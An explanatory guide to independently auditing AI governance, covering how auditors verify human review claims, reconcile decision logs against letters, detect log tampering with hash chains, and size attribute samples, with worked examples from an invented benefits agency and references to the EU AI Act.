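# Independent audits of AI governance: how to verify decision logs, reviewer competence and override records

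## What an independent audit of AI governance is

In an independent audit of AI governance, an outside person or firm examines whether an organisation controls its AI systems in the way it claims to. Organisations that use AI to help decide on benefits, loans or job applications often state that an employee reviews each output, that a log records each decision and that staff can overrule the system. Companies that build AI make comparable statements about how they test a model and who approves its release. The auditor compares these statements with the records, the systems that produced those records and what the people involved did.

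Auditing is newer in AI than in other fields. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable models, observes that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains do. AI audits vary in what they examine. An audit of a model typically feeds it inputs and checks the outputs for errors or biases. An audit of governance relies more on interviews and case studies and, according to *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026), tries to map who knew what, where and when. Diakopoulos adds that an audit produces information, which somebody else, such as a regulator or a citizens' group, still has to act on.

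### The parts of an audit

In this invented example, a benefits agency uses an AI system to read 96,000 claims a year and recommend an outcome for each. One of ten reviewers, the employees who check the system's output, must confirm or change each recommendation before the agency acts on it, which comes to 9,600 claims a year per reviewer. A reviewer's change to a recommendation is called an override. For each claim, the agency's decision log records the AI's output, the system version, the time, the reviewer and the outcome. The agency states on its website that a person reviews every decision.

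That statement is the claim, and it is too vague to test. It could mean that a reviewer read the claimant's file and formed a view, or only that a reviewer clicked a button. The auditor therefore needs audit criteria, the stated requirements against which to judge the evidence. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), allows criteria to come from several sources, including published standards, laws and the organisation's own policies. The result can depend on which source the auditor uses. If the agency's policy requires only a click, the agency may pass against that policy but fail against a law that requires more.

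Opinions differ on how precise audit criteria should be. In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, one commenter argued that audit questions should be as close to yes-or-no as possible, since auditors might be liable for false assurance. NTIA accepts that an audit may have to weigh several factors where no agreed standard exists, but holds that the auditor must then disclose its scope and method so that others can compare and trust the result. Both approaches have drawbacks. An auditor can easily check whether every decision carries a reviewer's name, but an organization can meet that criterion without reviewing anything. People care more about whether reviewers gave each claim real consideration, but two honest auditors could answer that question differently. Much of the work of setting criteria is breaking that broader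 question into checkable ones, such as whether the reviewer had the relevant documents and the authority to disagree.

Evidence is anything relevant to those questions, including log entries, payment records, interviews and observation of people at work. The auditor verifies the evidence and compares it with the criteria to produce findings, such as that eleven claims in March have no named reviewer. The auditor then draws an overall conclusion about the claim being audited.

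### Evaluations, internal checks and compliance reviews

A model evaluation measures properties of the AI system, such as how often its recommendations are right. It can form part of an audit but cannot replace one. If an evaluation found the agency's system correct in 95% of cases, the system would still make 4,800 wrong recommendations a year, and the result would not show how many of them the ten reviewers caught. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that risk at AI companies comes from the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance practices. They use the term "abstraction error" for testing a single component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole.

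Internal checks have the advantage that staff know where the records are and what the odd entries mean. NTIA expects self-assessments will often be the starting point for an outside examination, but it also warns that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Brundage and colleagues describe one way this happens at AI companies, where commercial deadlines put pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. ISO calls internal checks "first-party" audits and a customer's examination of its supplier a "second-party" audit. Only a "third-party" audit, such as a certification or statutory audit, is done by someone who is neither the organisation nor its customer.

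The term "compliance review" comes from the debate about frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Many of them have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit severe risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) defines a compliance review as an independent outside party's assessment of whether a company follows its own framework. The paper uses "review" rather than "audit" because the frameworks are voluntary, and because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance. It also distinguishes compliance from adequacy, which is whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risk. A company could comply fully with a weak framework. The same problem affects any audit that only checks an organisation against its own policy, so readers of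 an audit report should look at the criteria before the conclusion.

Homewood and colleagues cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell an external examiner about compliance problems they have kept from senior management. They also list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle to such reviews, so an auditor can't count on employees to be candid.

### Whether a control could work, and whether it did

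A control is a procedure meant to prevent or catch an error, such as mandatory human review at the benefits agency. A control can fail in two ways, and auditors test for each separately.

Design effectiveness is whether a control would work if people carried it out exactly as written. Suppose the review screen shows the AI's recommendation and the claimant's name, but not the payslips on which the claim depends. The design is ineffective because even a diligent reviewer could not spot a recommendation that misread the payslips.

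Operating effectiveness means that people carried out the control, and that it worked, throughout the audited period. Suppose the screen shows everything a reviewer needs, but managers switched off the review step for two weeks to clear a backlog. At the agency's average rate, about 3,700 claims would have gone out without review. An auditor who visited in any other week would have found ten people reviewing claims, which is why the definition covers the whole period.

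In that second case the agency's written policy was the same before, during and after the lapse. Evidence supports a claim to the extent that the auditor would expect to find something different if the claim were false. A review policy exists whether or not anybody follows it, so it is weak evidence that the control worked. The probability of finding the policy is close to 1 whether or not the reviews took place. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore about 1, and finding the policy should hardly change the auditor's estimate that the reviews took place. The policy still supplies audit criteria and is good evidence about the control's design, and an agency without one would need to explain why.

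Homewood and colleagues sort sources of information into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, concerns how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports, concerns how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information, including staff interviews, concerns how people are implementing the procedures, and technical information comes from the models and infrastructure. The "minimalist" review they describe uses only structural sources. It could establish that a company has made someone responsible for a safety decision, but it is unlikely to show that the person exercised that responsibility.

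A decision log is closer to practice than a policy is, but its existence proves little more. The auditor is interested in the population, meaning all the decisions made in the period, logged or not, and the log alone can't show which ones are missing. Even a complete log can be uninformative, because a careful reviewer and one who confirmed forty claims in a row without opening any could both leave the entry "confirmed, 14:02". To tell them apart, the auditor has to find traces that would differ, such as whether the reviewer opened the documents. A seeded-error test goes further. The auditor arranges for recommendations known to be wrong to appear among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch.

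### How confident the conclusion is

Auditors commonly offer either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the lower level, the auditor does a modest amount of work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the claim is wrong. At the benefits agency, this might mean interviewing two team leaders, reading the procedures and looking through a few dozen log entries. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence for a positive statement, such as that reviewers confirmed or changed the recommendations before the agency acted on them, apart from any exceptions the auditor lists. To gather that evidence, the auditor might also match the log against payment records, test a properly drawn sample of claims and watch reviewers at work.

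Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, and readers can't tell from the word "audited" on an organisation's website which degree of assurance it paid for. For frontier AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale of four levels. They also point out that AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds. For the agency, an obvious condition would be that it still runs the same version of the system with the same review screen.

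### Decisions about people and decisions about systems

The agency's 96,000 outcomes are decisions about individuals. Organisations also make decisions about the AI system itself, such as whether to release a model, start using a new version or go ahead with a required test unfinished. A governance audit may cover both kinds of decision, but the evidence for each is very different.

Decisions about individuals are numerous and similar, and they leave uniform records, so an auditor can draw a sample and calculate rates. An organisation might make only a handful of decisions a year about its AI systems, each different, and the evidence is likely to be scattered across minutes, messages, test reports and people's memories. An auditor can examine all of these decisions, but a percentage calculated from six cases would mean very little. The sequence of events matters more: which test results existed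 when the decision was made, who had seen them and who had the power to say no.

An override also differs between the two: for a benefit claim, it is a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, while for a release decision, it is a departure from a governance rule that would otherwise apply, as when an executive approves a launch before the safety tests are complete. Either can be justified, since the agency employs reviewers to override bad recommendations and a rule may have a sensible exception. In both cases the auditor looks for an override record stating who overrode what, when, on what authority and why.

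The two kinds of decision also affect each other. If the agency's managers approve a new version of the system, that decision shapes the recommendations in about 8,000 claims a month. An auditor who tested only the reviewers would miss the approval.

### The EU AI Act

Auditors can draw legally binding criteria from the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Its main duties, including those on logging and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, which either serve the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding on public benefits or scoring credit, or form part of products regulated under the laws in Annex I. Providers and deployers have different duties. In the definitions reproduced by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under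 its own authority in a professional capacity. The high-risk rules were due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new dates, confirmed by the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Systems already in use before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

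If the invented agency were in the EU, its system would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, includes a system that assesses entitlement to unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. The Commission classes this system as high-risk even though a person makes the final decision. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a case handler can avoid the high-risk duties, partly because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. A system's legal status can therefore depend on a claim about human review. The agency would be a deployer if it bought its system from a supplier, and also a provider if it had the system built and ran it under its own name.

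Under the Act, no outside auditor will automatically check any of this. Some high-risk systems need a conformity assessment by an outside body, but among the uses listed in Annex III, the European Union currently designates such bodies only for biometric systems. A benefits agency that wants its claims about human review independently confirmed would have to commission an audit or wait for a public body with audit powers to conduct one.

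## Testing whether decision logs are complete and unaltered

Most tests an auditor might run at the benefits agency draw their cases from the decision log. If the log leaves out some decisions, or if somebody has edited it, those tests cover the wrong set of cases. The auditor therefore needs to find out what an entry contains, whether every decision has one, and whether anyone has changed the entries since the system wrote them.

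### What an entry has to contain

To reconstruct a benefit decision, an auditor needs the claim number, the AI's recommendation, the data behind it (or a pointer to them), the system version, the reviewer, the outcome and the time of each step. The EU's AI Act does not list these fields for a benefits system. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk systems must be technically capable of recording events automatically over their lifetime. These records must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system once it is on the market and in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces in a crowd, so it does not require a benefits system to record who reviewed a decision. Biometric logs must give the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match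 and the people who verified the result.

Article 12 also concerns logs that the AI system generates by itself. The reviewer's actions may be recorded in the agency's case-management software, or not at all. A 2026 paper, *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, argues that ordinary system logs are not enough to comply where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than a single bad output. It is unsettled whether the Act requires more than ordinary logs, since its high-risk rules do not apply yet. Either way, a log of inputs, outputs and error messages can't support the agency's claim that a person reviews every decision.

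Some guides go further than the Act. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists six fields as mandatory: a system identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, an operator identifier and any risk flags. The appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* recommends logging the changes users make. Both guides are sensible, but they are not law. If a log lacks the operator identifier, the auditor can report a breach of the agency's policy, provided the policy requires that field, but would struggle to call it a breach of Article 12.

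### Two draft standards

Standards bodies are writing two technical standards to fill in the detail. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the logging of AI systems in general, and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it for the AI Act. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had just reached its final-draft stage and the European one its enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft. *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, lists a German version of the international standard's final draft.

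The catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1*, a standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) had announced exceptional measures to make key AI Act standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, following a published standard creates a presumption that a system meets the legal requirements only after the Commission has reviewed the standard against the Act and the EU's Official Journal has cited it.

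CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft of the international standard that went to a vote in November 2025, describes a log entry in general terms. An entry can include a timestamp, a label for the component or person that generated it, an event code (such as one for a user override), the data themselves and a severity rating. A separate clause sets out which information is required and which is recommended. Under the draft, organisations choose which events to log according to risk, so a system could follow the standard without logging every decision. If the benefits agency has a duty to hold an entry for each of its 96,000 claims, that duty probably comes from its own policy or its public statement about human review.

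The draft's documentation rules may matter more to an auditor than its list of fields. The system's technical documentation must justify the criteria for logging an event and the accuracy of the timestamps. It must also specify how the system handles failures, such as a log running out of memory. An auditor who reads this first will know whether a full log overwrites its oldest entries or stops accepting new ones, and can look for the resulting gap.

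The European draft mainly addresses providers. For Article 12, it defines traceability as the ability to use automatic logs to reconstruct how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that standard but contain little information about the reviewers. The draft's definition of an "event" is more useful here because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A decision letter sent without the expected review is therefore an event, and a designer could make the system log it.

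### Counting decisions from outside the log

An auditor can't find every omission from the log alone, so they need a second count of decisions from a source that the logging team does not control. Before requesting it, the auditor defines what counts as a single decision and which date determines whether it falls in the audited year. For example, a reviewer may decide a claim on 30 December, with the letter issued on 3 January. Without a rule for such cases, the two counts will differ even if the log is complete.

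The agency has three obvious sources, and each covers a slightly different set of cases:

| Source | Decisions it leaves out | Extra items it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Refusals | Instalments and back payments |
| Decision letters | Decisions the agency gives only by phone or online | Reprints and corrected letters |
| Requests to the server that runs the model | Claims that staff decide without the AI | Tests, retries and withdrawn claims |

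Payments are hard to fake, but they leave out applicants who received nothing, and those applicants have the most reason to care whether a person read their file. Letters cover both approvals and refusals, so they are probably the best starting point for this agency. Server requests are a useful second check because they are made before any reviewer acts. A request with no matching letter or withdrawal could be a case that somebody dropped.

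The auditor also has to find out how the second source is produced. If the letter software takes its mailing list from the decision log, the two totals will agree even when the log is missing thousands of claims. An invoice from an outside printing company is better evidence. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal bodies for Congress, lists independence from other sources as one of the things that make corroborating evidence strong. Its guide, *Assessing Data Reliability*, also tells auditors to consider whether somebody could have altered the source documents.

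The auditor also needs to check the copy of the log. An employee usually extracts it with a database query, and one careless condition, such as "status = closed", can drop every claim under appeal. The auditor can save the query's text, watch the employee run it, and compare the number of rows returned with a count for the whole table. CIGIE's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2021), a paper from the council of federal inspectors general, points out that the US government auditing standards (the Yellow Book) require auditors to assess computer-processed information whether they are given it or extract it themselves.

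### Matching letters with entries

Suppose the printing company's records show 96,000 decision letters for the year, one for each claim, and the log holds 93,120 entries. The difference is 2,880 cases, or 3% of the letters.

That subtraction can mislead, because missing entries and surplus entries cancel out:

letters − log entries = missing entries − surplus entries

A log that lacked 3,000 claims but contained 120 duplicates would show the same difference of 2,880, so the auditor matches individual claim numbers as well as totals. In this example, each of the 93,120 entries matches a different letter, so 2,880 cases are missing.

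Auditors have to match records in both directions. GAO recommends tracing from source documents to the database when auditors fear that records are missing, and from the database back to source documents when they fear that it contains ineligible cases or wrong information. At the agency, tracing letters to the log uncovers decisions that nobody logged. Tracing log entries to letters uncovers entries for decisions that never took place, and entries marked "approved" where the letter is marked "refused". A computer can match all the cases if both sets are electronic. If the letters survive only on paper, the auditor will have to trace a sample.

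Auditors can also look for gaps in the log's entry numbers. If the system numbers entries consecutively and the log jumps from 41,207 to 41,940, the auditor needs an explanation for the 732 missing numbers. Some databases skip numbers when a transaction fails, so a gap doesn't prove that someone deleted entries. An unbroken series doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a decision that never reached the logging software never received a number.

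Timestamps can reveal gaps that the numbers don't show. The agency handles about 384 claims on each of roughly 250 working days, so a Tuesday with nine entries stands out. GAO also suggests looking for dates in an illogical order, and an outcome dated before the AI's recommendation would be an example. Clocks on two servers may differ by a minute, so the auditor reads the documentation on timestamp accuracy before concluding that anyone wrote entries in advance.

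The auditor then asks for an explanation of every difference and tests each one. Some differences are harmless. For example, claims that staff decided on paper without the AI fall outside the population if the agency's statement covers only AI-assisted decisions. A server outage is more concerning, because the technical team's incident records may confirm that it happened and stopped the log from recording, but they won't show that reviewers checked the claims that went through in the meantime. The auditor needs other evidence for those claims or has to report that none exists.

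GAO allows three verdicts on data: sufficiently reliable for the audit's purpose, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. The verdict applies to a particular use of the data, not to the whole database. With 3% of its entries missing, the agency's log may be good enough to show which months were busiest, but not nearly good enough to support a claim about every decision.

### Whether the missing cases share a cause

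A loss of 3% might be minor if the cases had dropped out at random. But 2,880 claims is also about what the agency decides in eleven days, so the log could have been off for one eleven-day stretch, or a fault could have failed to record about eight claims a day all year. Either could be innocent, but auditors would need to ask different questions about each, and they can't tell from the total which one happened.

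To find out, the auditor compares the missing cases with the rest by date, office, claim type, system version and outcome. The letters and other agency records supply these details even where the log has nothing. Suppose the comparison by outcome gives this:

| Outcome | Letters | Log entries | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81,600 | 80,448 | 1,152 | 1.4% |
| Refused | 14,400 | 12,672 | 1,728 | 12% |
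| All | 96,000 | 93,120 | 2,880 | 3% |

In this table, refusals are more than eight times as likely as approvals to have no log entry. The agency's refusal rate would be 13.6% if calculated from the log alone, but it was actually 15%. The cause might be mundane. Perhaps reviewers refuse claims on a different screen, which a programmer forgot to connect to the log. A similar fault could omit overrides in particular, making every override rate the agency publishes wrong.

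If nobody can recover the missing cases, the auditor can still calculate how much they could change the error rate. Suppose a check of the logged cases finds that 2% of outcomes are wrong, or about 1,862 claims. If every missing case was right, the error rate for all 96,000 claims is 1.9%. If every missing case was wrong, it is (1,862 + 2,880) ÷ 96,000, or 4.9%. The true rate is between those figures, and an auditor who reports 2% is assuming that the missing cases resemble the logged ones. The missing cases are a bigger problem for the agency's statement about human review. Even if every entry shows a genuine review, the log supports that statement for only 97% of decisions, and the other 3% may lack an entry because nobody opened the review screen.

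Records can go missing in blocks. When GAO audited the spending data that US federal agencies submitted for the fourth quarter of the 2018 financial year, it found that 11 agencies had submitted nothing and that the data omitted awards from 39 financial assistance programmes. No sample of the submitted data, however large, could have included an award from an agency that had sent none. The same limit applies to sampling AI decision logs. GAO measured the accuracy of the submitted data separately, by comparing them with agency source records and other authoritative sources, and an AI auditor would do well to keep findings on completeness and accuracy separate too.

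### Showing that nobody has changed the log

Reconciliation shows that each decision has an entry, but not whether the entry was later changed. Someone with administrator rights could replace a reviewer's name, or fill in reasons the week before the auditor arrives, and the totals would still match.

A hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function, written H, turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and with a modern function nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs that share a string. In a hash chain, the system calculates the hash for each new entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

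h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is entry number i, h_(i−1) is the hash of the chain up to the previous entry, and the two bars mean that the system joins these values before hashing them. If somebody later alters the reviewer's name in entry 40,000, the hash for that entry no longer matches. Each hash feeds into the next, so the mismatch spreads through all 53,121 hashes from there to the end of the log.

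A hash chain protects nothing if the person who alters an entry can also rewrite the hashes. An ordinary laptop can recompute a chain of 93,120 entries within seconds, and the forged chain would be consistent. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The auditor therefore needs an earlier hash that somebody outside the agency has kept.

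To make later changes detectable, the agency sends its latest hash each night to an independent timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that it received that hash at that time. The hash reveals nothing about the claimants. To test the log, the auditor recalculates the chain from the entries and checks that it passes through the hashes in the signed statements. Anyone who altered an entry after its nightly hash was sent would have to forge the service's signature to avoid detection. Someone could still alter that day's entries, about 255 on average, before the hash is sent. Sending a hash every hour would leave less time to do so.

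A timestamp shows that an entry existed by a certain date, but it does not prove that the event happened when the entry claims. If an entry gives a March date for a review but its earliest timestamp is from September, somebody probably wrote it six months late.

A Merkle tree serves the same purpose with less work for the person checking. The system hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. To confirm that an entry belongs to the log with that root, a checker needs the entry and one hash from each level of the tree, at most 17 hashes for 93,120 entries. With a simple chain, the checker would have to recompute every link from the entry to the next hash that an outsider holds. A similarly short proof can show that today's log contains last month's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. The agency could print a reference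 on each decision letter so that a claimant's adviser could confirm that the claim's entry existed and had not changed.

Neither technique would have helped with the 2,880 missing cases. The chain over the other 93,120 entries is intact, because a decision that never reached the log leaves no gap in the chain. Hashing also can't detect an entry that was false from the start. If the software fills in "confirmed by reviewer 7" whenever a claim times out, the chain will preserve the false entry. A hash chain shows only that the entries have not changed since an outsider received the hash. It doesn't establish either part of the European draft standard's definition of integrity, "accuracy and completeness".

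Many organisations will have no hash chain. The auditor can then ask who has permission to edit or delete entries, and examine the database's record of administrators' actions. An old backup is also useful if a different team holds it. Comparing the March entries in an April backup with those in today's log will show any edits made since the backup, but not earlier ones.

### Linking each entry to a system version

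A log entry that doesn't identify the system version is of limited use, because nobody can tell which system produced the recommendation. Driouich and colleagues count this as a separate type of logging gap, alongside missing events, missing fields, short retention, and logging that is manual or covers only a sample of cases.

A label such as "version 2" may not identify exactly what produced a recommendation, because a change to a language model's instructions, or to the score above which a system recommends refusal, can alter recommendations while the label stays the same. A hash of the model file and its settings is more precise. The auditor can compare the identifiers in the log with the technical team's deployment records, and can run a logged input through an archived version to see whether it produces the logged recommendation. Some models give varying answers to the same input, so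 a mismatch on a single claim proves little for those models. The auditor needs further records to reconstruct what the reviewer saw on the screen.

The same comparison tests whether the records of decisions about the system itself are complete. If deployment records show that five versions went live during the year and the agency can produce approvals for only four, either someone released a version without approval or the record of its approval is missing. The count again comes from outside the records being tested, because a list of approvals wouldn't show a release that nobody approved.

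### Retention, privacy and logs that vendors hold

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 places the same duty on providers, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The 2026 European Union regulation that postponed the high-risk rules did not amend Articles 12, 19 or 26. But it lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, order operators it supervises to keep any data and documents it considers necessary to check their compliance.

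Six months is a short retention period for an annual audit. If the agency deletes entries after exactly six months, an auditor who arrives in January to examine the previous calendar year will find the entries for about 48,000 claims already gone. The agency may have met the minimum retention period and still have made reasonable assurance for the full year impossible. It can avoid this by appointing the auditor before the year begins and handing over extracts each quarter. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, the European draft standard requires agencies to keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. This may take longer than six months. For example, a tenant who loses a home after a wrongful refusal may not find a lawyer in that time.

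An organisation may also keep its logs for less time than it states. The tool that Driouich and colleagues built found every case of short retention in its test set, but only by comparing the period that an organisation gave in a questionnaire with the six-month minimum. An auditor can check actual retention by asking for an entry that is five months and three weeks old and seeing whether the organisation can produce it.

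Keeping all logs indefinitely would make audits easier, but they contain people's incomes, illnesses and family circumstances. Data protection law requires organisations to limit how much personal data they hold and for how long, and it takes precedence over Articles 19 and 26. Removing names and claim numbers from the log protects claimants but prevents the auditor from matching entries with letters. One compromise is to replace each claim number with a code that only the holder of a secret key can generate. The keyholder converts the numbers on the letters into codes, and the auditor matches these with the codes in the log without learning who the claimants are.

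Deleting an entry also breaks verification of a hash chain, because nobody can recompute a link once its entry is gone. To avoid this, the agency can generate a random value s_i for each entry, calculate c_i = H(s_i || r_i), and build the chain from the c_i values instead of the entries. It can later delete the entry and the random value but keep c_i, so an auditor can still check the chain. If the agency hashed entries without a random value, somebody could work out the contents of a short entry by hashing likely possibilities until one matched. The agency's lawyers would need to consider whether c_i still counts as personal data. With any method, the agency should record which entries it deleted, when and under which rule, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a lawful deletion from one meant to hide something.

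The duties to keep logs cover only logs under an organisation's control, and the agency may control very few of them if a supplier hosts the AI system. The 2026 regulation requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with most of its own suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. That requirement doesn't cover agreements between the provider and customers such as the agency, so the agency has to secure access to the logs through its own contract.

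An auditor should read that contract early and ask the vendor for extracts directly, so that agency staff do not handle them first. The auditor can also compare the vendor's log with its invoices. A vendor that charges for each request has little reason to leave any off the bill, so an invoice for 96,000 requests would be hard to explain if the log showed only 93,120. The auditor should also check whether the vendor may erase its logs when the contract ends. If so, and the agency changes supplier in June, the evidence for the first half of the year can disappear before the auditor asks for it.

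## Choosing which records to inspect and what a sample can show

At ten minutes a claim, an auditor would need 16,000 hours to read the benefits agency's 96,000 claims for one year. Auditors usually inspect a sample instead and draw conclusions about the rest. To find out how often staff carried out a control, auditors generally use attribute sampling, in which each record passes or fails a stated test and the auditor counts the failures. At the agency, the sample should come from the 96,000 decision letters, because the log lacks 2,880 decisions.

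### What the auditor decides before drawing a sample

The auditor starts by writing down what counts as a failure. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), a guide to auditing US federal accounts, tells auditors to define failures as control activities that staff did not follow, such as an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled. At the benefits agency, a failure could be a claim with no named reviewer, or one where the reviewer never opened the claimant's documents. The same 59 claims might contain no failures under the first definition and a dozen under the second, so an auditor who chose the definition after seeing the records could pick the one that gave the result they wanted.

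The definition also has to cover records that the auditor can't test. Under GAO's approach, the auditor replaces a sampled claim if the claimant withdrew it. If the evidence is missing, the auditor looks for other evidence and, failing that, ordinarily counts the record as a failure. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the US regulator of listed companies' auditors, has the same rule, so an organisation doesn't benefit from losing files. A random sample of 59 letters would have an 83% chance of including at least one of the 2,880 decisions with no log entry.

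The auditor next sets the tolerable failure rate, the highest rate at which they would still accept that the control worked. PCAOB suggests that 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants high assurance from the sample, and 10% or more when other tests add evidence. These figures come from financial auditing where, as PCAOB notes, a payment with no recorded approval may still be correct. At the agency, 5% would be 4,800 claimants. The auditor should report any failure, even when the rate is tolerable, because a single confirmed failure would contradict the agency's statement about human review.

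The auditor also chooses a confidence level, which limits the risk of accepting a control that failed too often. At 95% confidence, no more than 5% of samples would pass if the true failure rate were at the tolerable limit.

### How many records to inspect

Suppose a proportion p of all claims would fail the test. A claim drawn at random passes with probability 1 − p, so n claims all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. At confidence level C, the auditor wants that probability to be no more than 1 − C when p is the tolerable rate:

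(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sample that will do if the auditor finds no failures:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513 = 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 records. A tolerable rate of 1% requires 299 records, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The formula does not include population size, and 59 records are about as informative for nine million claims as for 96,000. According to GAO, population size generally matters little unless the sample is more than a tenth of the population.

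If one of the 59 claims fails, the best estimate of the failure rate is 1.7%, but the upper bound rises. The new bound is the value of p at which the auditor would still have a 5% chance of finding one failure or none:

(1 − p)^59 + 59p(1 − p)^58 = 0.05

The solution is about 7.8%, so the sample no longer supports a limit of 5%. An auditor who wanted to allow for one failure should have planned to inspect 93 records.

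Under GAO's table for testing controls, which uses 90% confidence and a 5% tolerable rate, a control passes if the auditor finds no failures in 45 records or one in 78. GAO tells auditors not to extend a failed sample and then judge the result by the same table, because that gives the control a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 5%, a sample of 45 will have no failures 9.9% of the time. Another 4.3% of the time, the auditor will find one failure in the first 45 records and none in the next 33, so the total risk of accepting the control is about 14%, not 10%.

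*Thematic Review Audit Sampling*, a November 2023 report from the FRC, the UK's audit regulator, describes auditors misreading 95% confidence as a 95% probability that an account balance is free of material error. The confidence level doesn't give that probability, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before sampling. Suppose earlier evidence gave a 90% chance that 5% of reviews had failed and a 10% chance that none had. After 59 clean records, there would still be about a 30% chance that 5% had failed.

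### Customary sample sizes and their critics

Audit firms often use smaller samples than these. *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (Christensen, Elder and Glover, 2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large international firms, five of which gave figures. Their usual settings for testing controls implied samples of 22 to 59 records. The FRC compared seven firms and found samples of 10 to 60 for controls that operate many times a day, though the firms seldom used the smallest or largest sizes. The next table shows the highest failure rate consistent with each sample size, at 95% confidence, when every sampled record passes.

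| Records, all passing | Origin of the sample size | Highest failure rate | Claims a year at the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Smallest in FRC's comparison | 25.9% | 24,900 |
| 22 | Smallest implied by Christensen and colleagues' survey | 12.7% | 12,200 |
| 45 | GAO's minimum for controls | 6.4% | 6,200 |
| 59 | Formula, 5% tolerable rate | 5.0% | 4,800 |
| 299 | Formula, 1% tolerable rate | 1.0% | 1,000 |

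Samples are smaller still for controls that operate less often. The firms in the FRC's review tested at least two to four instances of a monthly control. If a manager's monthly check failed in six months out of twelve, an auditor who tested two months at random would find nothing wrong 23% of the time.

*Sampling theory*, a page by Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, argues that auditors who see a control work a few times wrongly conclude that it worked every time. The FRC criticises how firms set their sample sizes. One firm did not use a statistical model for its control samples, and others struggled at first to explain how they had derived their methods from models that were sometimes decades old. Some smaller firms also cap their sample sizes. *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, says ICAS regularly finds such caps on its monitoring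 visits.

Ten clean records can't justify telling the public that staff review the benefits agency's decisions. Small samples are usually defended on the grounds that they are only part of the evidence. GAO generally uses 90% confidence for controls because auditors learn more about them from other work, such as interviews, observation and direct tests of the accounts. This is reasonable in a financial audit, where the auditor can check a balance directly if the control over it looks weak. It is less convincing at the benefits agency, where the auditor has been asked to verify the review itself.

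### Failures that cluster

The formula assumes that the auditor draws each record independently from the whole population. In a large organisation it may be cheaper to pick a few reviewers and take several claims from each. Suppose the auditor picks ten of an agency's 400 reviewers at random and inspects 59 of their claims, about six each. A reviewer who skips one review probably skips others, so a sixth claim from the same person adds less information than a first claim from another reviewer.

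Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one reviewer's claims are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if each reviewer's claims either all pass or all fail. With an average of m claims per reviewer, the sample loses precision by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

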